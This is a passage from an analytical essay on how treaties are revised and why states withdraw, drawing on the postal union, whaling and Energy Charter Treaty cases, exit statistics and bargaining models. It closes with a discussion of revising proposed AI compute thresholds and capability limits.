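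Japan's proposal failed by 27 votes to 41, with two abstentions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 September 2018* (2018). Under the three-fourths rule, Japan needed 51 of the 68 votes cast for or against, but the proposal would also have lost under the simple majority that Japan wanted to introduce. A day earlier, members had voted 40 to 27, with four abstentions, to adopt a declaration that reaffirmed the moratorium and called lethal research on whales unnecessary (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018*, 2018).

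The procedure was still usable. At the same meeting, three quarters of the voting members approved new terms for aboriginal whale hunts. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many delegates took the vote as proof that the two camps could still find a balance. The camps could agree on subsistence hunting by communities with a long tradition of it, but not on whether commercial whaling was acceptable at all.

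Japan announced its withdrawal in December 2018, just over three months after the vote, and ceased to be a member on 30 June 2019. It resumed commercial whaling the next day, but only in its own waters, and gave up its hunts in the Antarctic. The result looks much like a compromise that the members might have reached but never managed to.

### The Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investment in energy and lets investors bring arbitration claims against governments. It covers oil, gas and coal as well as renewable power, so governments that wanted to close fossil fuel projects risked claims for compensation. By the late 2010s that risk had become hard to reconcile with their climate policies.

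The parties to the Energy Charter Treaty started with an ordinary revision. According to the Energy Charter Secretariat, the conference that governs the treaty adopted a negotiating mandate in November 2019, after preliminary talks that began in 2017 or 2018. Negotiators held 15 rounds and reached an agreement in principle on 24 June 2022, and the conference was to vote on 22 November. Bonnechère's *Amendments to the Energy Charter Treaty* recounts that several parties then announced they would leave, largely over climate concerns, and the vote was delayed.

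These announcements came after the negotiators had settled a text, and there is no sign that the departing governments used them to seek a better one. They did not want any version of the treaty on offer. Their decision still blocked the revision for everyone else, because adoption required unanimity among the parties voting and the EU's member states could not agree on whether to support it. Wolters Kluwer's *The Completion of the Modernisation of the ECT* attributes the two-year delay to this lack of consensus.

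The EU resolved the dispute in 2024 by agreeing that it and Euratom, its nuclear energy community, would leave the treaty, while member states that wanted to remain could accept the revised version (Agence Europe's *Energy Charter Conference adopts modernisation of Energy Charter Treaty* (2024)). The EU gave notice of withdrawal that June. Its Council also obliged the remaining member states "not to prevent the adoption" of the text, according to *Why the Energy Charter Treaty Modernization Doesn't Deliver for Climate*, from the sustainable development think tank IISD. The conference adopted the revision on 3 December 2024. The departures had at first stalled the amendment, but they made it possible once the EU had settled the terms of its own exit.

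The revised Energy Charter Treaty enters into force 90 days after three quarters of the parties have ratified it, and then only among those that have (IISD, *Modernised ECT adopted by the ECT Conference*, 2025). Bélanger and Morin call this a soft veto, the type of amendment procedure with the fewest amendments. To avoid a long wait, the parties agreed to apply the new text provisionally from 3 September 2025, but any party could decline by notifying the depositary before 3 March (Energy Charter Secretariat, *The Energy Charter Conference adopts decisions on the modernisation*). IISD expected that constitutional law might force some governments to decline, which would leave them under the old terms.

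The law firm Fietta's *Contracting Parties approve amendments to the Energy Charter Treaty* notes that a state that withdraws before the revision takes effect stays bound by the original treaty for 20 years under its "sunset clause". A party that stays and ratifies could escape the old terms much sooner in its relations with other ratifying parties. A sunset clause thus makes leaving less useful, though several governments left anyway.

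### What the postal union had that the others lacked

| | Universal Postal Union | Whaling commission | Energy Charter Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Online shopping multiplied small packets | Most members came to oppose commercial whaling | Governments adopted stricter climate policies |
| Demand | Freedom to set delivery rates | Catch limits and easier voting | A revised text, and later exit whatever the text |
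| Procedure | Decision by a congress of members | Three-fourths vote | Unanimous adoption, then ratification by three quarters |
| Time taken | 11 months from announcement to decision, about 20 to the first new rates | 36 years from the moratorium to the failed vote, nine more months to exit | Five years from mandate to adoption |
| Who stayed | The United States | Japan left | The EU, Euratom and several member states left |

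The postal union renegotiated fastest, partly because a congress could adopt new rates and set their starting date. Its members were also arguing about money, which they could divide. They could adjust the size of the increases, the starting dates and the threshold for introducing new rates before other members until both the United States and its critics accepted the package. Whaling states and their opponents had less to trade, since one side objected to any commercial catch. The governments leaving the energy treaty no longer wanted anything the others could offer.

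Three cases chosen because a state gave notice cannot show how common each outcome is. For that, researchers have counted exits in bulk.

### How often states threaten, leave and return

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives, supplemented by the organisations' own records, for every exit from 534 international organisations between 1914 and 2022. They found 387 voluntary withdrawals and 101 suspensions. The withdrawals involved 127 countries and 90 organisations, and averaged three or four a year. That rate has not risen in recent decades, even though the number of organisations has.

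The count covers only formal organisations with a founding treaty, at least three members and an independent secretariat. It leaves out arms control treaties such as New START, bilateral investment treaties and the Paris climate agreement. The findings therefore apply more directly to the postal union than to a treaty that sets limits and has no organisation to run it.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, find that governments are more likely to withdraw when their preferences have moved away from those of other members and when their power is declining. They argue that a declining state pushes for change now because it expects to bargain from a weaker position later, while a rising state can wait. They found no consistent link with nationalism, populism or the authority of the organisation. By their coding, two thirds of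 withdrawals aimed at negotiating change. In *Exit from International Organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) write that states often exit after trying debate, votes and private deals inside the organisation without success.

About 90 percent of threats to withdraw never lead to an exit, but this figure does not show how often threats succeed. A threat can go unfulfilled because the other parties gave way, but also because the government was bluffing, a new government took office, or the leader was mainly addressing voters at home. The search method also favours public threats. If a diplomat mentions leaving in a private meeting and gets what he wants, the threat does not appear in newspapers or databases.

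Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call the conditions under which threats bring reform "quite nuanced". One of their examples is President Trump's 2018 threat to leave NATO, after which allies moved faster to meet their 2014 promise to spend 2 percent of national income on defence. The allies had made that promise before Trump took office, in the year Russia seized Crimea, so they had another strong reason to keep it. The effect of the threat is clearer in the postal case, because the members called a special congress as the American deadline approached and changed the rates there.

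Evidence on what happens after an exit is somewhat better. About half of the states that withdraw later return to the same organisation. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1980s and returned in 2003. It cited the agency's budget cuts and new hiring policies, but it also wanted international support for the Iraq war. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas caution that exit alone rarely brings deep change.

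Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), a study of 532 organisations, found that withdrawals rarely lead to an organisation's death, although the departure of founding members does raise the risk. When a powerful state leaves, reform or a return often follows. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, had linked the departure of several members to a higher risk of death. It applied hazard models, which estimate how the risk of an event changes over time, to withdrawals from 1815 to 2014.

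Reform may not go the way the departing state wanted. *Between Crisis and Revival*, an article on threats and exits in regional organisations, finds that the changes that follow often strengthen the institution. Whether any change occurs depends on outside opportunities and on how power and preferences are distributed among the members.

### Renegotiation after a lawsuit

Governments have renegotiated many investment treaties. Most of these treaties are bilateral, so a dissatisfied state usually has only one partner to persuade. According to Thompson, Broude and Haftel in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, governments had renegotiated or terminated about 300 of the more than 3,000 investment treaties by 2019.

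Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When do states renegotiate investment agreements?*, argue that governments seek new terms for bilateral investment treaties once they learn what the existing terms mean in practice. They usually learn this from an arbitration claim. A finance ministry may not notice a vague promise of "fair treatment" until an investor demands compensation under it, as happened to governments that devalued their currencies in the financial crises of the early 2000s.

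On this account, states can renegotiate without any threat. Both may have signed the same vague wording, and either could face the next claim, so they can have a common interest in fixing it. But when one state exports capital and its companies bring the claims, while the other is usually the defendant, they no longer share that interest, and the poorer state may have little to bargain with except the prospect of ending the treaty. Governments can also terminate the treaty, replace it with an investment chapter in a trade agreement, or pass domestic legislation, as Huikuri notes in *Constraints and incentives*.

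### Does giving way invite more threats?

If members reward one threat to withdraw, others may learn to make their own. In 1959 several countries threatened to leave the whaling commission over catch quotas. Britain and Japan stayed after the commission adjusted its policy. The Netherlands left, returned in 1962 after further reforms, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977. After its first return to UNESCO, the United States left again in 2018, later rejoined, and has announced another withdrawal, to take effect on 31 December 2026. Its complaint in 2018 was anti-Israel bias, so the earlier reforms had neither caused nor prevented that departure.

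The steady number of exits does not refute the objection. If organisations gave way more often, states would threaten to leave more often but follow through less often, so the number of completed withdrawals would stay flat or fall. The exit data therefore cannot show whether the postal union's concession encouraged other governments to try the same tactic.

Governments have some reasons not to threaten withdrawal repeatedly. A government that keeps announcing its departure and then staying loses credibility. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) argue in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* that leaving also damages a state's reputation. Political risk firms tend to downgrade countries that exit, other governments sign fewer treaties with them, and they are less likely to win an elected seat on the UN Security Council. The last penalty does not apply to the United States,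 Russia or China, which are among the states with the most leverage, because they have permanent seats.

Refusing to negotiate can also be expensive. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left by 2017, including France, Belgium and New Zealand. They may have been following Britain's example or may have shared its low opinion of the organisation. Either way, fewer members remained to fund it.

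Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend that organisations hold regular reviews in which all members can raise grievances, instead of answering individual demands as they arise. The postal settlement shows one advantage of deciding together. Option V set a rule for every country above a certain volume of imports and a later date for the others, instead of giving the United States a private discount. The other countries could therefore get the same right without threatening to leave. The herring states could similarly raise limits under a common formula tied to the size of the stock, instead of giving one fleet 20,000 extra tonnes.

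It is harder to show that open procedures reduce the need for threats. States gave notice in all three organisations even though each had such a procedure. The postal union reviewed rates at every congress, the whaling commission debated Japan's package and voted on it, and the energy treaty's parties had negotiated for years before the wave of exits. But because a state gave notice in every one of these cases, they would not include a review that satisfied everyone. Annual rate reviews might have settled the American demand more calmly, because the postal union's members were already moving in that direction. More frequent meetings would have done little for Japan, which was eight votes short of even a simple majority.

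## Whether easier revision prevents withdrawal

An easier procedure might have kept Russia in the CFE Treaty or Japan in the whaling commission, but only if several other things were also true. The claim that easier revision prevents withdrawal has four premises:

1. States leave because staying has become worse than leaving.
2. Some revised terms would still suit everyone.
3. The procedure can bring those terms into force before the state leaves.
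4. Easy revision does not destroy the value of the commitment.

Easier revision prevents a withdrawal only if premises 1 to 3 all hold for it. If each held for 80 percent of withdrawals, independently of the others, easier revision would prevent only about half of them. Premise 4 concerns the whole treaty, including states that never consider leaving.

### Do states leave because of the terms?

A government that leaves a treaty must have preferred leaving, so in one sense states always leave because staying has become worse. That explanation matters to whether easier revision prevents withdrawal only if the value of staying depends on terms that the other parties could change.

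Judging by some of Helfer's figures, easier revision may often prevent withdrawal. Of the 265 multilateral treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, 37 (14 percent) had lost at least one party by the end of 2004, and the share is lower for later treaties. He suggests that states may be abandoning outdated treaties, although older treaties have also had more years to lose a party. He also infers that exits cluster in a few treaties that turned out badly for many of their members. Updating might have saved some of those treaties.

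Other withdrawals have little to do with a treaty's terms. In *Re-election and Renegotiation*, Buisseret and Bernhardt model negotiations in which a government may lose office and its successor may not honour the agreement. They give the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal as examples. If the opposition in one of the herring states wins an election after promising to leave the treaty, a larger quota may not satisfy the new government, because its voters wanted to leave.

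Sometimes a state's reason for leaving passes without any change in the treaty's terms. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO in the 1950s, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965. Helfer reports that all of them returned within a few years and accepted the organisations' description of their absence as a temporary pause. A better amendment procedure would probably have made little difference to them.

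A state may also want to leave and become a holdout even though its quota is as fair as when it signed. Any revision that keeps it in then rewards it for not free riding. Trade agreements are different because a country that leaves loses its partners' lower tariffs.

Countries can even withdraw from a treaty to force new terms on the other members. At the end of the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and joined the new World Trade Organization. Developing countries then had to accept the whole new package, including obligations they disliked. The two largest traders had a way to revise the old agreement, but they left because withdrawal was a more effective way to revise it.

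Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas code two thirds of withdrawals from international organisations as attempts to negotiate change. Better terms could probably have prevented at most that share, because some of those governments, like Japan's, wanted terms that the other members would never have accepted.

### Are there still terms that suit everyone?

Suppose the herring stock can support a total catch of 500,000 tonnes a year, and one of the ten states has bought larger trawlers. If the treaty collapsed, that state would expect to average 65,000 tonnes a year over the long run, with a few very good years followed by a decline. Each of the other nine would expect 40,000 tonnes. Each state's expected catch without the treaty is its value of leaving, and it will not accept a smaller catch under the treaty.

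The ten minimums add up to 425,000 tonnes (65,000 plus nine times 40,000). The treaty can deliver 500,000, so 75,000 tonnes are left to bargain over. The trawler state could get any quota from 65,000 to 140,000 tonnes without giving another state a reason to leave.

Now suppose all ten governments become more confident in their own fleets. The trawler state expects to catch 110,000 tonnes outside the treaty, and each of the others expects 45,000. The minimum catches they would accept under the treaty now add up to 515,000 tonnes, which is 15,000 more than the stock can supply. No voting rule can produce a division of the catch that satisfies all ten.

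Some of these governments must be wrong, because unrestricted fishing would not yield more over the long run than the stock can support. A credible scientific assessment might lower their expectations and make agreement possible again. But even when every forecast is right, there can be no terms that all members would accept. If the eleventh state, outside the treaty, takes 100,000 tonnes a year, the members have only 400,000 to divide. They originally needed 425,000, so 400,000 would not satisfy them all unless the outsider's fishing also lowers what they would catch on their own.

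Tonnes of fish, like postal rates, are easy to divide, so the example is a favourable one. In arms control, an increase for one side is often a loss for the other. If one country needs 1,000 more tanks to stay in the treaty, its rival faces 1,000 more tanks, and only shared benefits such as inspections and lower spending can compensate.

A majority vote can impose new terms on states that are worse off under them, but it cannot stop those states from leaving. If the parties to the herring treaty voted to give the trawler state 150,000 tonnes, the other nine would share 350,000, or about 38,900 each. Each of the nine would then do better outside the treaty, where it would get 40,000.

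Payments between states can widen the range of acceptable terms. Helfer describes a study by Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach of cases in which one state harms another, for example by polluting a shared river. If the polluter is the stronger state, the victim can only pay it to stop. The victim then worries that the polluter will take the money and keep polluting, and the polluter worries that the victim will stop paying. Helfer suggests that restricting exit may reassure both. If so, states can agree on some mutually acceptable terms only when leaving is hard, which limits how far easier revision can replace restrictions on withdrawal.

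### Notice periods and revision lags

When a state gives notice of withdrawal, the other parties have a fixed time to change its mind. Under each of these treaties, a state could leave before new terms could take effect.

| Treaty | Notice required | Revision | Revision lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 12 months | Adjustment of an existing limit | About 14 months |
| Montreal Protocol | 12 months | Kigali Amendment on HFCs | Nearly 10 years |
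| Universal Postal Union | 12 months | New delivery rates, 2019 | About 20 months (11 to the decision) |
| CFE Treaty | 150 days | Flank agreement, 1996 | About 20 months from NATO's proposal |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | Changes the United States sought from 1997 | Never took effect |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Any amendment | None adopted |

Only the Montreal Protocol's adjustments come close, and the parties could eliminate the remaining gap by choosing an earlier effective date. The Antarctic environmental protocol reverses the usual order by requiring a state that wants to mine to win a vote on new terms before it can give notice of withdrawal.

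The table understates how useful revision is, because a government may stay if it merely expects better terms. The United States stayed in the postal union after the union's congress voted, months before any rate changed. Helfer mentions a similar case with the Warsaw Convention, the 1929 treaty on airlines' liability to passengers. The United States gave notice that it would leave, obtained the changes it wanted, and cancelled the notice before it took effect. He sees the notice period as a time when a threat to leave can lead to renegotiation without an exit.

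An adopted amendment delays withdrawal only while the dissatisfied state believes that the amendment will enter into force. Russia waited eight years for the Adapted CFE Treaty and then suspended the original treaty. The parties also have less than the full notice period to negotiate if a state has already stopped complying or decided to leave when it gives notice.

Drafters could make withdrawal slower instead of making revision faster. Helfer found that some treaties let states leave at any time, others bar withdrawal for the first few years, and others allow it only at fixed intervals. If the herring states could leave only every fifth year, they would know the date by which they had to settle any quota dispute. But Helfer warns that strict exit rules can discourage states from joining, or lead to widespread violations if compliance suddenly becomes burdensome.

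### How often the terms must change

If the value of leaving a treaty keeps rising, one timely revision may not be enough to prevent withdrawal. A simple model shows how often the parties would have to revise the treaty.

Let the value of leaving double every D months. Let each revision multiply the value of staying by at most k, so that k = 2 means that a revision can at best double what the treaty is worth to the restless state. If revisions take effect every T months, the value of leaving grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) between one revision and the next. The value of staying keeps up only if k is at least that large:

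k ≥ 2^(T/D), which means T ≤ D × log2(k).

With D = 24 and k = 2, log2(k) is 1, so a revision must take effect at least every 24 months. Montreal-style adjustments could meet that schedule, since they take about 14 months and the parties meet every year. If D is 4 instead, a revision must take effect at least every four months. In the 14 months that one adjustment takes, the value of leaving would multiply by 2^3.5, or about 11, while the adjustment could only double the value of staying. If the two values were equal at the start, leaving would then be worth more than five times as much as staying.

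| Longest interval between revisions | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 24 months | 14 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| D = 12 months | 7 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| D = 4 months | 2.3 months | 4 months | 8 months |

The formula limits the time between revisions, not the revision lag. Parties with a 14-month procedure could submit a new proposal every four months and have several in progress at once. But they would have to set the terms of each proposal for conditions 14 months ahead. If they expected the value of leaving to double every four months and it doubled every three, it would grow about 25-fold in that time instead of 11-fold, and the new terms would give the state less than half of what it needed.

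Revisions must also leave a margin beyond keeping pace, because the value of leaving, relative to staying, is highest just before each revision takes effect. Suppose this relative value doubles every D months and revisions come every T months. Just after one revision, staying must then be worth at least 2^(T/D) times as much as leaving for the state to remain until the next. If D is 24 months and T is 14 months, staying must be worth about 1.5 times as much.

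The model assumes that:

- the value of leaving grows at a steady percentage rate, and the value of staying changes only when the parties revise the treaty;
- the government can compare the two values on one scale, and leaves as soon as leaving is worth more;
- only one state's situation changes;
- the other parties can raise the value of staying by a factor of k every time.

Some of these assumptions make revision look more urgent than it is. Real governments care about their reputation, must give notice, and may wait if they expect a better offer. If the value of leaving grew by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, the parties could revise less and less often.

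The assumption about k is wrong in the opposite direction, because the other states cannot keep making concessions of the same size. In the first herring example, they could raise the trawler state's quota to at most 140,000 tonnes. Suppose the state's value of leaving starts at 65,000 tonnes. It passes 140,000 after about 27 months if it doubles every 24 months, and in less than five months if it doubles every four. After that, no terms are acceptable to both sides, so even an overnight procedure would not help.

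The limit could rise if the trawler state's growing fleet also reduced what the others expected to catch without a treaty. If each of them expected 30,000 tonnes instead of 40,000, they could give up as much as 230,000 tonnes. The treaty would last longer, but mainly because the others had become too weak to refuse further concessions.

### Planned renegotiation

If parties can change a treaty easily, a state may doubt that its partners' promises will last. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that the right amount of flexibility makes promises more credible. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models states that know they will gain from cooperating but do not know how they will share the gains, and that learn about this as they gain experience with the agreement. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more reason they have to limit the agreement's duration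 and plan to renegotiate.

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows why easier revision can help prevent withdrawal. It set export quotas to support the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. They settled on an agreement of limited duration with a renegotiation at the end, so the African exporters could accept small quotas for the time being.

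*Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) reports that 19 percent of agreements in the Continent of International Law sample have escape clauses and 70 percent have withdrawal clauses. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, have neither clause and no limit on their duration. Koremenos argues that the details of the clauses, such as approval requirements and notice periods, prevent abuse.

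A commitment can evidently survive some flexibility, since nearly all the agreements in the sample have some. But the figures cover only what negotiators wrote, so they do not show whether flexible treaties lose fewer members. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* does not show this either. It tested the reasoning on a random sample of agreements from four fields of international relations, and found that states use limited durations more when they face more uncertainty and are more averse to risk, and less when the cost is higher. This suggests that negotiators choose their clauses sensibly.

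Practice also differs by field. *Flexibility Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Treaties* (Boockmann and Thurner, 2002) examined 400 environmental treaties, protocols and annexes and found that all had unlimited duration and only 11 percent set a date in advance for a possible revision. Environmental negotiators mostly rely on amendment rules instead of planned expiry.

### Investments that states cannot recover

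Boockmann and Thurner accept that easier amendment can lead governments to voice their objections instead of leaving, but they argue that it also puts irreversible investments at risk, which economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose one herring state could scrap old boats at a cost of 20 million euros, and the recovering stock would then bring it 30 million. It would gain 10 million if its quota lasted. But after scrapping the boats it could no longer threaten to fish more, so states that kept theirs could demand part of its quota at the next talks. If it expects to lose 15 million as a result, scrapping the boats would leave it 5 million worse off, so it keeps them.

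Majority voting adds a risk even if past investment does not weaken a state's bargaining position. Suppose the same state has an even chance of being outvoted at the next meeting and losing 15 million. Its expected loss is 7.5 million, so scrapping the boats still brings an expected gain of 2.5 million. A government that dislikes risk may keep its boats anyway, or may refuse to join a treaty that allows amendment by majority vote.

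Environmental treaties commonly involve investments that owners cannot recover if the rules disappear. A 1954 convention on oil pollution limited how much oil a tanker could discharge and let owners decide how to comply. The 1973 MARPOL convention instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which are an expensive investment of this kind.

Boockmann and Thurner therefore expect states to choose stricter amendment rules when they have more to lose, and some of their evidence fits. Only 3 percent of main treaties let amendments take effect unless states object, compared with 71 percent of the appendices to annexes, where less is at stake. Treaties from the 1990s also have less flexible rules than those from the 1970s, which Boockmann and Thurner attribute to more substantial obligations. But appendices also hold technical details that need frequent updating, which would explain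 their looser rules equally well. Bélanger and Morin studied a larger and later collection of treaties and found no trend over time in how easily parties can amend them. Boockmann and Thurner leave a proper statistical test to later work.

The economist Bård Harstad has developed the investment argument furthest, for climate agreements. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) models countries that emit greenhouse gases and invest in green technology over many years. A treaty sets their emissions but leaves investment to each government. A country that has already built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so it gets a smaller allowance in the next negotiation. Countries that foresee this build fewer wind farms. Harstad cites a 2008 newspaper report that leaders seeking concessions on emissions said countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on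 renewable energy.

In the model in *Climate Contracts* (Harstad 2012), countries can invest less before new talks than they would with no treaty. If there are many countries and the technology is expensive and long-lasting, a series of short agreements can leave every country worse off than no agreement. A longer agreement delays the problem, because countries invest efficiently until the last period before it expires. The best agreement therefore becomes harder to satisfy as its expiry date approaches, which pushes countries to keep investing.

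Harstad agrees with Koremenos that uncertainty favours shorter commitments, since nobody knows what emission limits will make sense in fifty years. According to Boockmann and Thurner, Koremenos counts the expense of organising and conducting talks, while Harstad's model adds a cost she does not emphasise, the investment that countries hold back because they expect the talks.

Yet Harstad argues that parties can renegotiate, as long as they do so before the old terms expire. They could set strict emission limits that stay in force, let countries invest, and then meet to relax the limits to a sensible level. A country that had not invested would badly need looser limits and would bargain from a weak position, so every country would want to invest before the meeting. In the model, this can produce the best possible outcome, even though observers would see governments weaken their ambitious promises.

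He made the proposal to policymakers in the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *Designing Climate Treaties* (2015). Under it, commitments would last indefinitely unless all signatories agreed to change them, much like trade agreements, which seldom expire but which governments often renegotiate.

That rule is a hard veto, the kind of procedure that easier revision is supposed to replace. It protects countries that have invested, but also governments that simply prefer the old terms. The rule works only if the old terms remain in force when talks fail. This part of Harstad's analysis assumes the agreement is binding, so no country can walk away. Boockmann and Thurner doubted that similar solutions from contract law could work between states, because no court can impose the old terms on a country that stops complying.

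Withdrawal causes the same problem. Helfer notes that states invest less in compliance when they fear that their partners may leave. The herring state that scrapped its boats can lose quota after a vote, but also because a neighbour threatens to leave at six months' notice. Easy revision would weaken investment considerably in a treaty that nobody could otherwise leave or change, but it may add little to the problem where members can already leave quickly, especially if a change needs large majorities and the old terms apply until it takes effect.

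Harstad also describes a case in which the damage to investment encourages countries to join. In his simplest model of participation, at most three countries form a stable agreement, because each of the others does better by free riding. The agreement can be larger if its members choose its duration after they see who has joined. When one country stays out, the rest may sign only a short agreement and wait for it to return. Investment then falls everywhere, which also hurts the country that stayed out. The prospect of this loss gives countries a reason to join.

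These results assume simplified, identical countries. Harstad notes that only two global climate agreements, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, can be compared with theory, and that two cases are not enough. The hold-up problem is a good reason to be careful with short agreements, but its size in practice is unknown.

### Separating the procedure from the treaty

Counting withdrawals from treaties with easy and difficult procedures would not show whether easier revision prevents withdrawal, because the treaties may also differ in how likely states are to leave them. Bélanger and Morin's averages are only correlations for the same reason. If negotiators allow easy changes mainly to technical rules that few states would leave over, easy revision will look more effective than it is. But if they add flexible clauses where they expect trouble, the clauses will look useless or even harmful.

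One way to reduce this bias is to compare parts of the same treaty. Boockmann and Thurner found that 35 percent of protocols and about 30 percent of annexes and first-level appendices had different amendment rules from the main text. The members and their general relations are the same across these parts, so differences in how members respond to a proposed change are better evidence of the rule's effect. States normally have to withdraw from a treaty as a whole, so this comparison would have to count lesser refusals, such as objections, opt-outs and violations.

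Researchers could also compare a treaty before and after its amendment procedure changed. The SOLAS convention on ship safety switched to tacit acceptance in 1974, while some other shipping conventions kept explicit acceptance for longer. If withdrawals and violations fell only among SOLAS members, that would be good evidence that tacit acceptance reduces them.

Close votes would provide even better evidence. A state whose proposal narrowly passes probably differs little from one whose proposal narrowly fails, apart from the outcome. If the losers withdrew much more often over the next five years, revision probably kept the winners in. But parties seldom vote, and those of the Montreal Protocol never have. Japan lost its 2018 vote in the International Whaling Commission by too wide a margin for this comparison.

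Researchers could also study events that change a treaty's value for reasons unrelated to its amendment clause. Arbitration claims are one example, and *When do states renegotiate investment agreements?* links them to renegotiation. Researchers could compare what happens after such claims under treaties that are easy to revise and treaties that are not.

Withdrawal is so rare that it is hard to tell whether amendment procedures reduce it. Bélanger and Morin's collection contains 335 treaties with an amendment procedure and 356 without one. At the 3.5 percent rate Helfer found for multilateral treaties in general, about 12 of the treaties without a procedure would have lost a member. If having a procedure halved the risk, about 6 of the treaties with one would have lost a member. Chance could easily produce a difference of six treaties, so even a large effect might not show up.

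The records also omit many cases in which revision kept a state in a treaty. Helfer's count leaves out unrecorded threats to withdraw and notices that states cancelled before they took effect, such as the American notice of withdrawal from the Warsaw Convention. A researcher would have to collect private threats and cancelled notices from diplomatic archives to see how often revision prevented withdrawal.

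## How proposed and existing limits on AI can be revised

Limits on AI have almost no record of amendments, refusals and withdrawals, while arms control and environmental treaties have decades of them. Researchers can therefore judge how governments would revise limits on AI only from the wording of drafts and a few recent laws. How a limit would be revised depends largely on what it restricts.

### Decisions, abilities and computation

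A delegation limit restricts which decisions or tasks people may hand to AI systems. A capability limit forbids systems that can do certain things, whoever uses them. A compute threshold limits the computation that developers may use to train a system, that is, to adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. Engineers count this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a trillion trillion of these steps.

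Governments worried about cyberattacks by AI could agree to different kinds of limits. A delegation limit would require an officer to approve each attack but would not restrict how powerful the software could be. A capability limit would ban building any system able to break into a well-defended network unaided. A compute threshold would ban training any system with more than a set number of operations, even one designed only for translation.

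| Limit | What a revision changes | What inspectors would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation limit | The list of reserved decisions, or how much a person must do | Who actually made a decision |
| Capability limit | The forbidden ability, the test for it or the pass mark | What a system can do, including under conditions nobody tested |
| Compute threshold | A number, and the rules for counting towards it | How many chips ran, for how long and on what |

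Compute is the easiest of the three to measure. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, cite the argument that it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", because it comes from physical chips that few companies make. But experts disagree about whether to count only initial training or also later refinements and the computation used to run the finished system.

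Tests of ability are much less reliable. Small changes in a question's wording can alter a system's score, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report that a system that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is different from helping a novice to make a weapon. This asymmetry matters for setting a pass mark.

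Limits on delegating decisions to machines need evidence about people as well as machines. An officer who has ten seconds to look at each strike a computer recommends, and approves every one, complies with a rule requiring human approval but may decide very little. According to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026), public information does not always show how involved people were in particular attacks.

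Limits on AI also differ in how quickly they become outdated. A rule that a person must approve each nuclear launch means much the same however good AI becomes. A compute threshold weakens over time, because developers find ways to get more ability out of the same computation. If better methods cut the computation needed for some dangerous ability by a factor of ten, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^23 to keep that ability out of reach.

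Researchers disagree about whether thresholds should fall with this progress. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that they must, because the danger comes from what a system can do. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that governments need to defend a fixed limit indefinitely. They expect that whoever has the most computing power will keep the most capable systems and can use them to defend against weaker ones, so regulating the moving frontier would be enough. Their argument is stronger for cyberattacks, which better software can help to repel, than for dangers with no good defence.

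### A thousandfold disagreement

Even if governments agreed on how to revise a compute threshold, they would still have to agree on its initial level. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or for verifying them. Four of these set a strict threshold above which training would be illegal.

| Proposal | Strict threshold (FLOP) | Lower threshold for licensing or monitoring (FLOP) |
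|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 | None |
| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The highest strict threshold is a thousand times the lowest, and the lower thresholds differ by the same factor. Miotti and Aguirre would allow, with a license, training runs ten times larger than those Scher and colleagues would ban. Proposals from 2023 and 2024 widen the range. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds for regulation of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Andrea Miotti co-wrote the 2023 plan that proposed 10^21, which is one ten-thousandth of the licensing threshold in his 2025 plan, though the two plans would impose different duties.

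Part of the disagreement is about enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can still find most facilities with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (an H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia), provided that nobody is hiding them. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container and looks ordinary from outside. At an H100's rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second, those 100 chips would take about 117 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and 320 years to reach 10^27. Real training runs are slower than this. A lower threshold is more protective on paper but much harder to enforce, because each downward revision moves the limit towards facilities that inspectors cannot find.

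People who propose thresholds expect them to need frequent revision. Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months.

### A council of two

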